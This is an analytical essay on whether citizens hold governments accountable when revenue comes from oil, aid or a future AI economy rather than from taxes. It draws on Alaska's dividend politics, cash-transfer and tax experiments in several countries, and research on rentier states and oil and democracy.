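A collapse in oil prices in the mid-2010s left Alaska with a deficit of about $4 billion. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of the dividend, reducing it from an expected $2,052 to $1,022. The Chilkat Valley News reports that he defended the cut to a standing-room crowd of about 130 people by saying that a few more years of high payments would end the program. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year, like other spending.

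Dividends became a central issue in state politics. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising full payments under a formula from the 1980s. He proposed them in every annual budget, but legislators of both parties approved far less, according to KYUK's *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (2026). When Walker ran for governor again in 2022, the Peninsula Clarion observed that many residents judged him mainly on the size of their checks. He told the paper that he had thrown himself "on the permanent fund grenade". He finished third in the 2022 primary with 22.8%, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska gubernatorial and lieutenant gubernatorial election, 2026*.

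Walker ran again in 2026, and in June he proposed ending the program with a single payment of $10,000 to each eligible Alaskan, if enough of them endorsed the idea on their dividend application forms. A Democratic rival called the plan "fiscally irresponsible". Walker received 4.4% of the vote in the August primary, according to an unofficial count in the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Summary Report* (2026). That result does not cleanly measure support for the buyout, because the ballot had 17 tickets and Walker was by then talking about paying a dividend, as Stone (2026) reports in *Former Alaska Gov. Bill Walker wants to boost development, stabilize finances*.

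Voters also did not simply choose whoever promised the most money. Wilson (2026), the Republican runner-up, pledged in her official candidate statement to restore the dividend set by the old formula. She got 28.1% in November, while the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won with 50.8%, according to *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff* (Bickerton, 2026). Kreiss-Tomkins had called the old formula unrealistic and suggested $1,000 to $2,000 as a starting point. Democrats did well across the country that year, so his victory alone is weak evidence of what voters thought about the dividend.

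He did promise to keep the program, however, and says in Alaska Public Media's *Why Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins thinks he can win the Alaska governor's race* (2026) that no budget compromise is possible without protecting it. Alaskans seem to have made the dividend very hard to abolish without being able to stop legislators from shrinking it.

Alaskans' sense of ownership may help explain the dividend's survival. Wilson's campaign site, Bernadette for Governor, calls Alaskans "shareholders" and says the dividend is not welfare. This claim of ownership could replace the retiree's claim to have paid in. People living on an AI dividend could make it too, even if they had never had a job.

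### What the dividend competes with

About 618,000 people applied for the 2025 dividend, so a dividend of $1,000 costs the state about $618 million. Walker's running mate, a former state revenue commissioner, estimated that ending the dividend would free about $1 billion a year starting in 2028.

Alaska legislators have cut both the dividend and public services. The 2024 dividend of about $1,360 used 25% of the legislature's yearly withdrawal from the fund, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). A bipartisan working group of legislators had recommended 50%, along with a constitutional guarantee. In 2025 the legislature reduced services significantly and set the dividend at $1,000, the lowest inflation-adjusted amount since payments began, according to the Juneau Empire's *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference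 committee*. Budget negotiators did not fight over the figure as they had in earlier years (Alaska Public Media, 2025).

The trade-off between Alaska's dividend and school funding was clear in 2026. The House's first draft combined a $1,500 dividend with nearly $158 million extra for public schools (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). Sabbatini, in the Juneau Independent, reports that the final compromise included a $1,000 dividend, a $200 energy payment and $144 million more for education. Divided among 618,000 people, that $144 million would have added about $233 to each check.

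Kreiss-Tomkins says that school funding has fallen in real terms for eight years, often because of the governor's vetoes. The dividend does not fully explain the decline, since oil revenue was weak for much of the period and the state had other ways of raising money. It abolished its income tax in 1980, and Walker's proposal to restore it failed. Kreiss-Tomkins also complains that Hilcorp, a large privately owned oil company, pays no state corporate income tax.

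Cutting the dividend takes the same amount from everyone, so it takes a much larger share of a poor family's income. Walker's veto cost a family of four about $4,100 regardless of income. An income tax could have raised the same money mostly from richer people. Legislators evidently found it easier to shrink a payment that nearly every voter receives than to tax incomes, which suggests that sending a payment to the whole electorate protects it less than one might expect.

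### Winning votes with transfers

Recipients may also reward whoever pays them. From 2005 to 2007, Uruguay's new left-wing government ran an emergency cash program for poor households. Officials used a score based on household characteristics to decide who qualified. In *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011), Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito compared very similar households just on either side of the cutoff. Those that got the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and the difference persisted after the program ended.

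Since the payments had stopped, fear of losing them cannot explain the lasting support. The researchers think poorly informed voters had learned from the program which politicians cared about people like them. That is a reasonable way to judge a government, but it also means the party that introduced an AI dividend might benefit for years, including in elections fought over other issues.

The evidence from Mexico is less clear. The Progresa program paid poor families who sent their children to school and took them for health checkups, and the government randomly chose which villages to enroll first. The political scientist Ana De La O found higher turnout and more votes for the ruling party in villages enrolled longer before the 2000 election. But, as Loeffler notes, Imai and colleagues later reexamined the evidence and found no significant effect. Recipients were also told that their benefits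 did not depend on how they voted. A large public transfer does not always increase support for the ruling party, even when it reaches people shortly before an election.

Neither program let local politicians choose which supporters to pay. Clientelism, the exchange of favors for political support, depends on that kind of choice. A mayor might send a water truck to families who display his poster, or find medicine for a voter who promises to back him. People who need such favors may vote for a politician they dislike.

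In *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022), Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues tested whether greater security would weaken this arrangement. They randomly chose which households in Brazil's dry northeast would get cisterns to store rainwater. Families with cisterns asked politicians for fewer private favors, especially if they had probably been in a clientelist relationship before. They were also less likely to vote for the sitting mayor. Incumbent mayors usually have the most to hand out, so they had the most to lose when people no longer needed favors.

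Regular cash payments can apparently have a similar effect. Anderson Frey found in *Cash transfers, clientelism, and political enfranchisement* (2019) that Bolsa Família, a federal program for poor Brazilians, made local elections more competitive and reduced mayors' advantage in seeking reelection. The federal government set the rules, so mayors could not easily claim the money as a personal favor.

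### Rules that limit the payer's power

A simple model shows why transfers can either strengthen or weaken a politician's hold over voters. Suppose someone has an income $y$ that the politician cannot touch and a benefit $b$ that the politician controls. Let $p$ be the chance that voting the wrong way would cost them the benefit, $u$ the value they get from a given income, and $v$ the value they place on voting freely. They give in to pressure if

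$$p\left[u(y+b)-u(y)\right]>v.$$

A secure income from elsewhere raises $y$, which makes the benefit easier to give up. If $u$ is the natural logarithm and the benefit is worth $50, losing it lowers $u$ about four times as much for someone with $100 of other income as for someone with $500. The cisterns had this effect, and nobody could take them back after an election.

Rules can also lower $p$. A published formula keeps officials from choosing recipients one by one, and a secret ballot keeps them from knowing whom to punish. Automatic payments and a right of appeal also limit officials' power over individual recipients. Conditions tend to raise $p$, because somebody has to decide whether each recipient has met them. A caseworker who can stop a payment over a missed appointment has power over the recipient even without mentioning politics, as parents on American welfare seem to have learned.

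The Brazilian evidence does not carry over easily to a society that lives on an AI dividend. Bolsa Família freed people from their mayors' influence by making them less dependent on local favors, but the money came from the federal government. If a national government paid nearly everyone's entire income, $y$ would be close to zero for anyone without savings, and they would have no other payer. Their freedom to vote as they liked would depend almost entirely on keeping $p$ low. Giving citizens their own stake in AI companies might raise $y$, if the government could not easily take it back.

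Even good rules of this kind would not protect the size of the payment. Alaska's legislature cannot withhold the dividend from people who vote against it, but since 2016 it has paid everyone less than the formula in state law requires.

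## Whether people who pay no tax demand less of their government

Alaskans notice when legislators shrink their dividend, because the money reaches them every October. Most public money never reaches anyone's bank account, and according to an old argument in political science, people watch it closely only if they helped pay for it. If so, rentier states, which are funded by oil, aid or other money they don't have to raise from residents, would face a less demanding public.

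The argument is that paying tax makes people more willing to monitor officials and punish them for waste or theft, and that needing tax gives a government reasons to listen. One effect could occur without the other, since a public might complain loudly to a government that has no need to respond. If the claim about citizens is right, people in a state that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies would ask fewer questions about the budget, even if elections still worked well.

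*Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin 2016) gives two Ugandan examples of how paying a government might lead people to demand more of it. In 2012 investigators found that almost $20 million in foreign aid had vanished from accounts in the prime minister's office, and donors responded by cutting $300 million in payments. The media covered the scandal heavily but reported no protests. The same year, market vendors in the town of Lira, who paid fees to trade there, dumped buckets of stinking trash in front of City Hall because the city had stopped collecting it from the market. Collection quickly resumed. The fees may not explain the difference, though, because the trash was also driving away the vendors' customers, while the missing aid had no such visible effect on anyone's daily life.

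### Why paying tax might matter

Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining the same amount. People judge gains and losses against their income before tax. Someone who pays no tax therefore sees any public service as a gain, which corruption only makes smaller. A taxpayer starts with a loss, which lasts until the government has returned the full value of the tax in services.

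In a simplified version of Martin's model, a government has $T$ to spend per person, provides services worth $G$, and wastes or steals the rest. People feel losses $\lambda$ times as strongly as gains, where $\lambda$ is greater than 1. Punishing the government costs a citizen $c$, in time or risk, and brings a satisfaction of $\beta$ times the harm they feel. Citizens then punish if services fall below

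$$G^{*}_{\text{untaxed}} = T-\frac{c}{\beta} \qquad\text{or}\qquad G^{*}_{\text{taxed}} = T-\frac{c}{\lambda\beta}.$$

If $T$ is 10, $c$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 2, untaxed citizens tolerate anything above 5, while taxed citizens demand at least 7.5 from a budget of the same size.

Other researchers propose different causes. People may care more about money they worked for, or about money they have held in their hands, even if it was a gift. A tax bill also gives people some idea of how much money the government has and which officials are spending it, whereas oil revenue can arrive without most residents knowing. Or taxpayers may feel that public money belongs to them (known as "revenue ownership") and expect to benefit from it.

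Which of these is right matters a good deal for AI revenue, because people without jobs could not earn the money that funds their government. But a government could still publish its budget, give people money and then tax some of it back, or persuade them that the revenue is theirs.

### A game with ten coins

Researchers in Kampala, Uganda, tested the argument with a game for two strangers, one playing a citizen and the other a leader. The version described here is from *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) and builds on an earlier design by Martin. The game used coins worth 100 Ugandan shillings each. Citizens took home 4,500 shillings on average, three times the participants' median daily wage.

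In the tax version, the citizen receives a "wage" of ten coins and pays five in tax. The researchers double the tax, so the leader gets a group fund of ten coins. In the windfall version, the citizen receives five coins and pays nothing, and the leader gets ten coins that the researchers describe as oil money, foreign aid or a grant. In both versions, the leader then decides how much of the fund to keep as a salary and how much to pass to the citizen. The citizen can then pay one coin to make the leader lose four, which nobody receives.

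Suppose the leader passes on three coins:

| | Tax version | Windfall version |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen's wage | 10 | 5 |
| Tax | 5 | 0 |
| Leader's fund | 10 | 10 |
| Citizen's total after receiving 3 coins | 8 | 8 |
| Leader's total | 7 | 7 |
| Citizen's total after punishing | 7 | 7 |
| Leader's total after the fine | 3 | 3 |

Once the leader receives the fund, each player has the same number of coins in both versions, so any difference in how citizens behave must come from how they think about the fund.

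Citizens meet a different, anonymous leader in every round, so they never gain money by punishing and give up a coin only to express their displeasure. Before learning the leader's decision, they say whether they would punish a leader who passed on nothing, then one who passed on a single coin, and so on. The smallest amount they would accept without punishing is their punishment threshold. Citizens would punish the leader in the table if their threshold were four, but not if it were three.

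Martin ran the first version in 2012 and 2013 with 371 people from low-income neighborhoods. Taxed citizens set thresholds (the share of the fund they insisted on) 13% higher than the others did, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*, although the organization's abstract describes the 13% as a higher likelihood of punishing. Among adult men who earned wages, the group with the most experience of paying tax, thresholds were 30% higher.

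In the later experiment, which had 415 citizens, the tax raised thresholds by 0.42 coins, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 0.64. Taxed citizens therefore demanded about 42 shillings more from a fund of 1,000. The effect is real but small compared with average thresholds, which were between 4.3 and 5.4 coins across the Ugandan games. A tax also raised thresholds in a similar game in Ghana.

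Martin tested loss aversion by giving the power to punish to an observer who had no stake in the fund. Observers were no more likely to punish when the leader was dividing a citizen's tax money. Martin concludes that taxation makes people more willing to punish because they feel the loss themselves, not because they believe leaders should generally treat tax money more carefully. But revenue ownership would explain the result equally well, since observers had no reason to feel that the fund belonged to them.

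### When people only hear about taxes

Much larger surveys found no effect. In *On Revenues and Accountability* (2018), by de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, interviewers told 3,653 Ghanaians and 3,186 Ugandans that their government would soon receive a large sum. Everyone in a country heard the same figure, but some were told the money would come from taxes and others from oil or foreign aid. They then invited people to sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, to text their member of parliament, and to donate part of their interview fee to watchdog groups.

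About 60% signed the petition and roughly half donated. They were no more willing to act over taxes than over oil or aid, even if they paid taxes. Some 500 current and former members of parliament saw no difference between the sources either.

The surveys and the games may not conflict, because nobody in the surveys handed over any money. If the effect comes from parting with money, hearing a sentence about taxes might not produce it. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest further reasons. People may think officials can steal any money in the government's budget equally easily, or they may already feel entitled to oil and aid money. Most Ghanaians and Ugandans also pay tax mainly through the prices of things they buy, so they may not think they have contributed much.

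One result supports the explanation about theft. Ugandans were more willing to act when they heard that aid would go to charities and similar organizations, which they considered less likely to misuse it. They may monitor public money more when they think it is likely to do some good.

The surveys are also evidence against the idea that oil and aid make people passive. Some participants may have signed or donated to please the interviewer, so the totals probably exaggerate how active people are in ordinary life. But the pressure to please was the same whichever revenue source participants had heard about.

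### What information can replace

An earlier experiment suggests that knowing how a government spends its money can have some of the same effects as paying tax. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) varied both the source of government revenue and what people learned about spending among 1,863 Indonesians during a public awareness campaign. A simulated tax made people more willing to monitor the government and take action against the incumbent. However, once people in the windfall group received information about spending, they cared as much about misused money as the taxed group did.

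This is encouraging for a government funded by AI, because a state can publish its accounts without taxing anyone. But the effects on politics were limited. Martin notes that the tax made people who were already politically active more likely to turn against the incumbent, but only if they had little information. It did not make people more active in general. Other researchers later used Paler's data and code to reproduce seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's database entry on the study, *Keeping the Public Purse*.

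### Money that people earned or held

The Ugandan players called their coins a wage but had done no work for them. Sjursen (2023), in *Accountability and taxation*, therefore separated the effect of earning money from the effect of holding it. Sjursen recruited Americans online, and the main analysis covers 739 who played citizens. Each citizen sorted pictures for five minutes and ended up with $1 after any tax. The leader received $2 and could keep it or invest it in a common pool. The pool grew by half, and the two players then shared it equally. Citizens could pay 5 cents to take 50 cents from the leader.

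The treatments differed only in where the $2 came from. It was either a windfall or the product of the players' work, and it either went straight to the leader or passed through the players' accounts before a 50% tax. Sjursen measured how much of the fund a leader could invest and still get punished. These are the effects compared with a windfall that went straight to the leader, in standard deviations, with 95% margins of error:

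| | Straight to the leader | Held by the players, then taxed |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall | 0 (baseline) | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.36) |
| Earned | 0.04 (−0.17 to 0.25) | 0.19 (−0.01 to 0.38) |

Taxing money that people have held probably makes them a little more demanding, but Sjursen's experiment was too small to show whether earning the money matters. Sjursen concludes that taxation raises demands when people have both earned and held the money, but the figures do not really show that the combination has more effect than its parts added together. The separate effects of earning and holding add up to 0.17, mostly from holding, and the combined effect is 0.19, which is only borderline significant.

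The Ugandan games point the same way, because taxing unearned coins raised thresholds there too. Comparing raw averages, Sjursen puts the effect of taxing unearned money at 5.4% of the fund in Martin's game, 2.2% in the later Ugandan game and 4.3% in the American one. (The later Ugandan figure is about half the estimate of 0.42 coins, which adjusts for differences between the players and between the staff who interviewed them.)

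The combined effect appeared among Americans who worked full-time but not among those who didn't, which is less encouraging for a society without jobs. Sjursen made several such comparisons, so this difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that people react to a tax on earnings because they are used to paying one.

### A tax campaign in Congo

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government sent collectors door to door to register property owners and ask them to pay a tax that hardly anyone had paid before. The government chose at random which of the city's 356 neighborhoods the collectors would visit. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* compares the neighborhoods they visited with those they did not.

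The campaign raised the share of owners who paid the tax from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also raised the share of residents who attended a town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government at a drop box downtown from roughly 16% to 21%, a 31% increase. Taking part cost people about a day's household income in transport and lost time, so they did not take part just to be polite. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

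Loss aversion does not explain this result well, because nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed neighborhoods paid nothing, and those who paid were no more likely to participate than those who didn't. People whom the collectors had registered participated more, whether or not they paid. Many of them came to bargain. One person at a town hall complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?"

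Weigel considers bargaining the most likely explanation, though some of the people who took part had already paid and had nothing left to withhold. Residents of the taxed neighborhoods also came to believe that the government had more money, lost less of it to theft, and had a greater duty to provide services. These beliefs may have made speaking up seem more worthwhile.

These two explanations have very different implications for AI revenue, because people who aren't taxed can still learn that their government has money and a duty to spend it well, but they can't threaten to withhold taxes.

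### Making oil and aid money feel like one's own

If taxpayers demand more because they feel they own the revenue, other methods might create that feeling without a tax. *Owning It* tested this in further rounds of the coin game. Before the leader received a fund of oil money, some citizens were told that five of the ten coins were "the share of the oil money that belongs to you". Their thresholds rose by 0.44 coins, although they never held those coins. The same message about foreign aid raised thresholds by 0.40 coins. Both increases were about as large as the one from the tax.

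Telling citizens that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans and benefit people like them made no difference. People apparently responded to a specific personal share rather than to a general statement about the nation.

After the game, citizens rated how strongly they agreed that the fund belonged to them. Those who agreed more strongly also set higher thresholds, and the researchers estimate that felt ownership accounts for about half of the effect of the tax and of the aid message. The evidence about oil is weaker because the message raised thresholds without detectably raising felt ownership. De la Cuesta and colleagues attribute this to the less sensitive scale they used in that experiment. The message may instead have raised thresholds by telling people how many coins were theirs. Someone who was just told that five coins are theirs has an obvious reason to reject an offer of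 four, regardless of how they feel about the fund.

The researchers then used a national survey to try to create the same feeling of ownership over Uganda's real revenue. They analyzed responses from about 845 heads of household. Interviewers told some of them how much oil or aid money the government had received in the past ten years, and what their village and household could have bought with an equal share. These participants then planned how they would have spent their household's share. The exercise raised felt ownership by about 0.3 standard deviations.

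The information did not make people more active on average. Participants could send an anonymous message to an official, have the researchers donate to an anti-corruption group instead of a health charity, or pay about three US cents to text for information. An index of these actions rose by only 0.04 standard deviations for aid and 0.02 for oil, with a margin of error of about 0.17 either way. The index rose by about 0.2 among people with low political efficacy, who doubted their own influence or the government's ability to perform, and fell slightly among everyone else. Both changes could be due to chance, and the researchers had predicted larger effects among people with high efficacy. They suspect that some participants were disheartened to learn how much money had already come and gone.

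### The test in Peru

In *Public Resources and Accountability*, Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked people in Peru whether any of the money in their municipal budget belonged to them, and the most common answer was "No, not at all". Yet the law already treats mining revenue as something people have a claim to. Local governments receive a share of the tax that mining companies pay, partly as compensation for the removal of natural resources.

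The researchers surveyed 1,950 people in four districts that received about as much from mining as from local taxes, so interviewers could truthfully quote the same sum for either source. Some people heard only where the money came from. Others also heard a sentence saying they had a claim to it, either because companies were extracting resources from their community or because people like them paid taxes.

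People felt slightly more ownership of the money when they heard about taxes than when they heard about mining, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The extra sentence raised felt ownership of tax money a little, an effect that was only borderline significant, and did not detectably raise it for mining money. Neither hearing about taxes nor the extra sentence made people more likely to sign a request for the mayor to explain the budget at a public meeting, or to give up a tenth of their survey payment to send the mayor a postcard.

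Alvarado and colleagues report more interest in monitoring the government among people who heard the extra sentence about taxes and said they felt some ownership of public money. This is weak evidence, because they did not plan the analysis in advance and it compares a self-selected group with the whole control group. People who feel that public money is theirs were more interested in monitoring it without any message, so the comparison would probably show a difference even if the message had no effect.

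A single sentence is a much weaker intervention than Uganda's budgeting exercise, and it resembles the general statement about all Ugandans that failed in the game. The Peruvian result therefore does not rule out creating a sense of ownership over resource money. Together with the Ugandan survey, it shows that a brief message is not enough and that even a strong sense of ownership may not lead people to act.

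The study also provides some evidence against the fear that people will try to take windfalls for themselves. Among the few who sent postcards, those who had heard the message about mining asked for fewer personal favors and more public goods, such as services for the whole district, than those who had heard the message about taxes. The comparison involves only 65 people.

### What a public would need to know about AI revenue

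People who live on an AI dividend would probably still pay some tax, at least on what they buy. But this may not keep them interested in the budget, because people easily overlook such taxes. In Peru, 42% of the control group said they had paid none of five common taxes, including sales tax, in the past year. The message about taxes increased the sense of ownership only among people who remembered paying at least two of them.

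The public would first need to know how much money the government was collecting. Suppose it collected $600 billion a year from AI companies in a country of 300 million people. Few residents could judge whether that was a lot or whether the government was spending it well. A yearly letter could list each resident's share, $2,000, and how the government had spent it. The Ugandan games suggest that such a letter would do more to make people demand good government than a slogan about AI belonging to everyone.

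The government could go further by paying out the $2,000 and then taxing some of it back. De la Cuesta and colleagues cite scholars who have proposed this for oil revenue, arguing that the public could then hold the government accountable with less monitoring. The Ugandan games suggest that people would also demand more from whoever spent the tax. The American estimate for windfalls that players held before the tax is also positive, but too imprecise to be conclusive. Sjursen argues that people should receive the full amount first and pay the tax later, because money the state deducts in advance never feels like theirs. That would make the tax easier to evade, but it would also give people a payment they could withhold, as in Kananga.

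Knowing the figures would not be enough if people believed the money belonged to someone else. Leaders may encourage that belief. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's oil "my oil", according to de la Cuesta and colleagues. An AI company that funded public services could similarly present its payments as generosity, and people tend to examine gifts less critically than money they are owed. People would also need to believe that speaking up could change something, and the Ugandan survey did not produce that belief in its respondents.

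The games support only part of this. They show that people will give up a little money to punish a leader for misusing funds, even when those people neither earned the funds nor paid into them. But the researchers measured this punishment within minutes, in pairs of strangers, with at most a few days' pay at stake. Players didn't have to persuade neighbors to join a protest or follow a budget for twenty years. The effect that lasted for months, in Kananga, came from a real tax that people could refuse to pay.

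Punishment also always worked in the games, where a citizen could spend one coin to make the leader lose four. A public that no longer funds its government would have to find another penalty that its leaders fear.

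## What happens to governments that do not depend on their citizens for revenue

A government that taxes wages has a selfish reason to want its people to be healthy, educated and employed. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) claim that AI would remove that reason. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people partly because people's work brings in taxes and profits, and partly because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. Oil-rich states provide evidence of what happens when the first motive is weak.

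### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine describe the curse in five steps:

1. Companies use AI in place of junior staff, mostly by not hiring them, and then replace people higher up until some firms need nobody.
2. AI overtakes even exceptionally talented people, so skill no longer helps anyone rise from a poor background.
3. Production comes to depend overwhelmingly on capital, natural resources and control of AI.
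4. States and companies that earn their money from AI get no return on investing in people, so they stop.
5. Most people lose their influence, gradually or suddenly.

In step 4, the economic change becomes a political one. Drago and Laine accept that many parents would want human teachers for their children even if AI taught better, but doubt that anyone would pay those teachers. Governments fund schools partly because educated adults earn more and pay more tax, and that return would disappear if AI replaced those adults at work.

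Simple arithmetic shows how the incentive changes. Let $s$ be the share of government revenue that comes from citizens' earnings, $E$ those earnings and $R$ total revenue. If tax rates and other revenue stay the same, then

$$\frac{\Delta R}{R}=s\,\frac{\Delta E}{E}.$$

A 10% fall in citizens' earnings reduces a government's revenue by 7% if 70% of that revenue comes from those earnings, but by only 1% if 10% does. Suppose a school program would use 2% of the budget and eventually raise earnings by 5%. It would increase revenue by 3.5% in the first country and 0.5% in the second, so a ruler who cared only about revenue would fund it only in the first. If the other 90% of the second country's revenue came from AI companies, a 10% fall in their profits would reduce revenue by 9%, so that ruler would fund what the companies need, such as power stations.

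Governments want more than revenue, and elected ones need votes. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. But they expect AI to weaken governments' incentives to invest in citizens more than oil does. Oil states still need people to run ministries and armies, which AI might eventually do. Oil can also run out, which gives rulers a reason to prepare citizens for other work. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

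### Rentier-state theory

Economists in the early twentieth century used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to foreign governments. In a 1970 study of Iran, Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its current meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi later added that the rents must go directly to the state and that only a few people produce them, while everyone else distributes or spends the money. Ross (2001) points out in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that this definition covers oil and many minerals but not crops, which employ far more people and usually earn money for private sellers.

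Ross collected several explanations of how such revenue might keep autocrats in power. They can keep taxes low, so fewer people demand a say in return. They can buy support with jobs, subsidies and contracts, or use the money to stop independent business groups and associations from forming. They can also spend it on soldiers and secret police. Oil wealth might also help them without any strategy on their part. Economic growth usually moves people into skilled jobs and gives them more schooling, which makes them better at organizing and harder to replace, but growth based on oil may do neither.

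These explanations imply different lives for citizens. A ruler who buys support may give people free hospitals and comfortable government jobs, while one who relies on the police can leave them poor. Rentier-state theory therefore predicts that citizens will have little say in government, but it does not clearly predict whether they will be well off.

Some specialists doubt that taxation leads people to demand an account of how rulers use the money. John Waterbury, a scholar of the Middle East, found little evidence that it had ever done so there. Harsh taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

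### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He predicted each state's score on a 10-point democracy scale from its score five years earlier, its fuel and mineral exports as a share of the economy, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD. States that exported more oil scored lower. Fuel exports equal to about 45% of the economy, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait in the mid-1990s, lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points.

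The predicted damage was greater in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if average income had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

Ross found only partial support for the proposed explanations. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and adjusting for this made the estimated effect of oil 17% smaller. Adjusting for military spending made it 6% smaller. Either most of the effect had other causes, or these measures were too crude to capture the proposed ones. The link between taxes and democracy also weakened when Ross allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect, which counts against a theory about how political systems develop over generations.

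A more basic problem was that ten of the 15 states most reliant on oil were in the Middle East or North Africa, so something else about the region might explain why they were autocracies. When Ross controlled for being on the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60%, though it remained statistically significant. It lost significance when he compared each country only with itself over time, a result he reported in a footnote.

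Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made that comparison the center of a much-cited challenge in 2011. In simplified form, they estimated

$$D_{it}=a_i+b_t+\theta\,O_{it}+\dots$$

where $D_{it}$ is how democratic country $i$ is in year $t$ and $O_{it}$ is its oil income. The term $a_i$ absorbs everything lasting about a country, such as its religion or colonial history, and $b_t$ absorbs worldwide trends. If oil harms democracy, $\theta$ should be negative. Using records that went back to 1800 and covered 163 countries, Haber and Menaldo found that it was, if anything, positive. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time. Democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose in only eight of them, while it seemed to improve in 19.

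Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. They objected that the country-by-country analysis had no control group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, which made oil look harmless, but countries without oil became much more democratic over the same period.

Andersen and Ross also argued that oil's effect on democracy had changed. Before the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. According to one estimate, this raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies at more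 than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil differ before and after about 1980, they found that oil hindered democracy in the later period, even when they compared each country with itself over time.

The estimated size of that curse depends heavily on when it is assumed to have begun. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the break came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross believe governments' control of oil profits was responsible, but they say they cannot prove it without better data on nationalization. Oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, and a wave of democratization followed that mostly missed the Middle East, perhaps for reasons unrelated to oil.

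Later research has not fully settled the question. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that countries with more oil are less democratic on average, with large differences between regions and institutional settings. But *Does oil really curse democracy?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent 2018) found no robust long-run effect on any of four measures in 127 countries between 1974 and 2012. Most of those years came after the nationalizations, so Andersen and Ross's explanation for the earlier null result does not account for this one.

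Some of the disagreement may arise because oil affects autocracies and democracies differently. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), Ross concludes that oil helps autocracies survive. He notes that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. He finds oil's effect on existing democracies unclear. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few suggest that it protects rich democracies and endangers weak ones. A study that averages over all countries could therefore miss a real effect on autocracies.

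He also has a good answer to the suggestion that bad government causes reliance on oil instead of the reverse. Dictatorship and war scare off drillers, and rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometer as poorer countries do. This should make troubled countries look poorer in oil than they are, which would make any oil curse harder to detect.

Institutions that existed before the oil also seem to matter. *Oil discoveries and democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared countries with estimates of how they would have developed without their largest discoveries. Democracy scores were 8% lower on average, but did not change significantly in India and Colombia, which were already fairly democratic. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbors. Guyana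 recently became a major oil producer, but its politics have so far not been transformed as the theory predicts. Swenson and Schmoll call this "politics with resources" in *Ballots over Barrels*.

There is reasonably good, though not conclusive, evidence that oil revenue helps autocrats stay in power, but only weak evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies.

### Windfalls in Brazilian and Colombian towns

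Comparing towns within one country avoids many of these problems because the towns share national laws, courts and much of their history. In Brazil, the federal government gives municipalities more money once their population passes certain thresholds, so researchers can compare towns just above a threshold with towns just below it.

*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) found that larger transfers led to more observed corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. Sitting mayors were nevertheless more likely to win reelection, according to Todesco's *More Transfers, More Corruption*, an article from the researchers' university. This may be because voters can see a new clinic but not the full budget, so a mayor with more money can build the clinic, steal more than before and still look competent. The chance to steal may also attract worse rivals, who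 are easier to beat.

VoxEU's *The political resource curse* cites evidence that additional federal funds improved education in Brazilian municipalities, and argues that services can improve even as local government gets worse.

Oil money seems to have brought Brazilians less benefit. Petrobras, the national oil company, pays royalties to municipalities, including those near offshore wells. According to an early version of *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, by the economists Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels, offshore wells leave the rest of the local economy unchanged, so they come close to isolating the effect of the money itself. The 2013 version found that municipalities with more oil reported spending much more on public services. But surveys and administrative records showed that services, infrastructure and household incomes improved by less than this spending implied,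 if at all. Waste and theft are the most obvious possible explanations.

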